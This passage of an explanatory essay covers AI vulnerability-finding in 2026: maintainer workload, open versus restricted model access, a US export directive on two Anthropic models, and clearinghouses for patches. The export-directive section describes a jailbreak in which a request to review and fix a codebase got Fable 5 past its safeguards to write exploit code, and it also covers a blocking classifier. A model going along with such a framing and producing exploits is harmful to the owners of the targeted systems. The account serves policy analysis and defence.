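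At first, maintainers complained mainly about false reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, permanently ended the project's bug bounty because it attracted so many poor reports written with AI. Without payment, people have less reason to submit a model's output unread, but careful researchers also lose a reward. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes one who was reluctant to keep sending good work to programmes that could no longer distinguish him from someone with no credibility. The article predicts that some experienced researchers will move to private research and invitation-only bounties.

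The reports then became more accurate. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at OpenSSF, told Poireault that maintainers now face many genuine findings. He dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders their stronger models. Robinson says Stenberg and others have completely changed their minds and now see value in AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The security firms that check Anthropic's findings also confirm most of them.

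Accurate reports are better for users, but they can mean more work for maintainers. A maintainer can close a false report once someone recognizes it as false, while a true one needs a patch, a test, a release and often a public notice. OpenSSL's developers said in August 2026 that their security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Because those figures include enquiries, the number of vulnerabilities to fix may not have risen as sharply, but someone still has to read every message. Duplicates add to the reading, and people reporting to a private list can't see whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

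Some companies have the same problem. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

People who search for vulnerabilities can help by filtering their findings before reporting them. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (November 2026), Wolf and Cochran described a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH on six open-source projects. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports. That is still an average of about 16 per project, and as the post's title suggests, the reported bugs then need to be fixed.

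### Open release or restricted access?

DARPA and the AI developers responded differently to the dual-use problem. DARPA made the AIxCC finalists publish their systems, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI similarly gives approved defenders cyber capabilities that it withholds from other users.

The best argument for open release is that nobody knows in advance which defenders matter. Important libraries often depend on a few volunteers, who may live anywhere and have no contract with an AI company. These volunteers can use public code without asking permission, and outsiders can inspect and improve it, as the researchers who built OSS-CRS did. Attackers can use it too, but AIxCC's systems probably added little to what they already had, since fuzzers were already public and the systems went no further than triggering a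 crash.

This argument is weaker for a very capable model, which may also be able to write the attack. AIxCC's release was also less open than it appears, because most of the published systems need a commercial model. If the company or a government withdraws that model, a free program built on it stops working until someone adapts it to another model.

Restricted access has the great advantage of giving defenders time. If they can use a model for several months before attackers have anything as good, they can fix the flaws it finds while few others know about them. Mozilla's work with Mythos Preview is the best example, since everyone who updated Firefox benefited. Partners given early access can also fix shared open-source libraries, which protects people who never had access to the model.

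But the time helps only organisations that can fix what they find. Mozilla has paid engineers to do this, while a volunteer with a long queue of reports may still be working through it when other models catch up. Many partners also search mainly their own private code. A small hospital that runs different software gains nothing from those searches, and its technicians can't use the strongest model to check that software themselves.

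### The export directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government put much stricter limits on access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

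Three days later, the government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major case of the United States applying export controls directly to AI models rather than to chips or other hardware.

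Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon found what it considered a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that gave the model Mythos-level abilities. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Engadget, 2026) adds that US officials were reportedly also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If true, the second concern is the better argument for the order, since Mythos 5 lacked many of the safeguards meant to make Fable 5 safe for the public.

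As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is almost exactly what AIxCC asked its competitors to do. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write that exploit code.

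If these tests are right, the government took little away from attackers by blocking Fable 5. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a stake in the result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The tests also don't show whether a different jailbreak could expose the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a general way around the safeguards of models like these.

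On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 US organisations, including government agencies and private companies (Berker, 2026, *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. He added that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity.

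Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic says it stops the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic stops Fable 5 from answering requests to find vulnerabilities because attackers might make the same requests. Maintainers who want to check their own code therefore get the weaker model, while approved organisations can use Mythos 5.

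Many defenders objected to the directive while it was in force. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 security experts and company leaders signed a letter asking the government to withdraw it, and argued that it could help US adversaries more than it hurt them. Kelley's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) counts more than 30 signatories and notes that the letter cited the need to patch vulnerabilities in networks. The argument is strongest for defenders abroad, who depend on much of the same open-source software as Americans but did not benefit from the partial return of 26 June.

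The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it approved. OpenAI complied but objected. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. A company that runs its own access programme also picks its customers, but a customer it refuses can try another company, while a government can block access to all of them at once.

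As a remedy, Anthropic proposes a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than widely available tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique Amazon found would score low on the first factor. Such a scale could help officials decide when to intervene, but someone other than the developer would need to do the rating.

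### Attempts to speed up repair

The companies that supply the models accept that vulnerabilities are being repaired too slowly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the founders of Akrites, a programme the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, warns that the pace of discovery is "rapidly outstripping maintainers' capacity to patch vulnerabilities". Three months earlier, several of the same companies had contributed to $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort through vulnerability reports and fix the flaws.

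Akrites has a shared response team that receives reports in confidence, removes duplicates and works with maintainers on a fix. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), organisations had often worked on the same flaw separately and sometimes sent conflicting patches. Maintainers still decide what enters their projects. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will produce and release the fix itself as a "maintainer of last resort".

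The organisers also plan to help operators of critical infrastructure install a fix before the public notice appears. ITmedia's *「AIによる攻撃からOSSを守れ」ビッグテックや金融、通信企業が取り組むAkritesプロジェクトとは* explains that Akrites measures success by whether a patch is running on real systems, since attackers can use AI to derive an attack from a published patch in hours. This is a better measure than the number of patches released. But early access creates another favoured group, and a small business outside it will learn of the flaw at about the same time as the attackers.

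The US government began a similar effort, Gold Eagle, in July under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies, which take part voluntarily. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle's main jobs as coordinating who scans what, checking findings, removing duplicates and getting patches to the right people quickly. The program sends reports to software makers through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

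The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" and announced that the Gold Eagle programme was already taking in vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) considered the promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security, whose founder co-wrote an international standard on handling vulnerability reports, also sees value in a clearinghouse that checks findings and removes duplicates before maintainers receive them.

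Choosing which vulnerabilities to leave unrepaired may be the more realistic goal. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat conference in August. CISA has its own difficulties. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to vulnerabilities, was leaving.

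Neither Gold Eagle nor Akrites appears to have published figures on repairs. Akrites has had little time to produce any, since it was due to start accepting reports only in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Companies and foundations announced at least five such projects within about two months, including separate ones from IBM and Red Hat, Chainguard, and Nvidia. Unless the projects coordinate, maintainers could receive reports of the same flaw from several clearinghouses.

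The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly events where staff used frontier models to search the public code of nine government departments. They recorded 407 findings, including ways to bypass a login or run code on a government server, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some were already known and covered by other protections, while others were zero-days. The departments fixed every critical or high-risk weakness they judged exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had used one.

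The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not counting the time of the staff who checked and repaired the code. The centre found that many models near the frontier were similarly good at scanning code if people divided the task well. If that holds elsewhere, defenders and attackers without access to the best model lose less than the dispute over Mythos 5 implies. But agents still produced candidate findings faster than people could check them. Unlike most open-source projects, the British departments owned the code and had staff to repair it, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to accept a patch.
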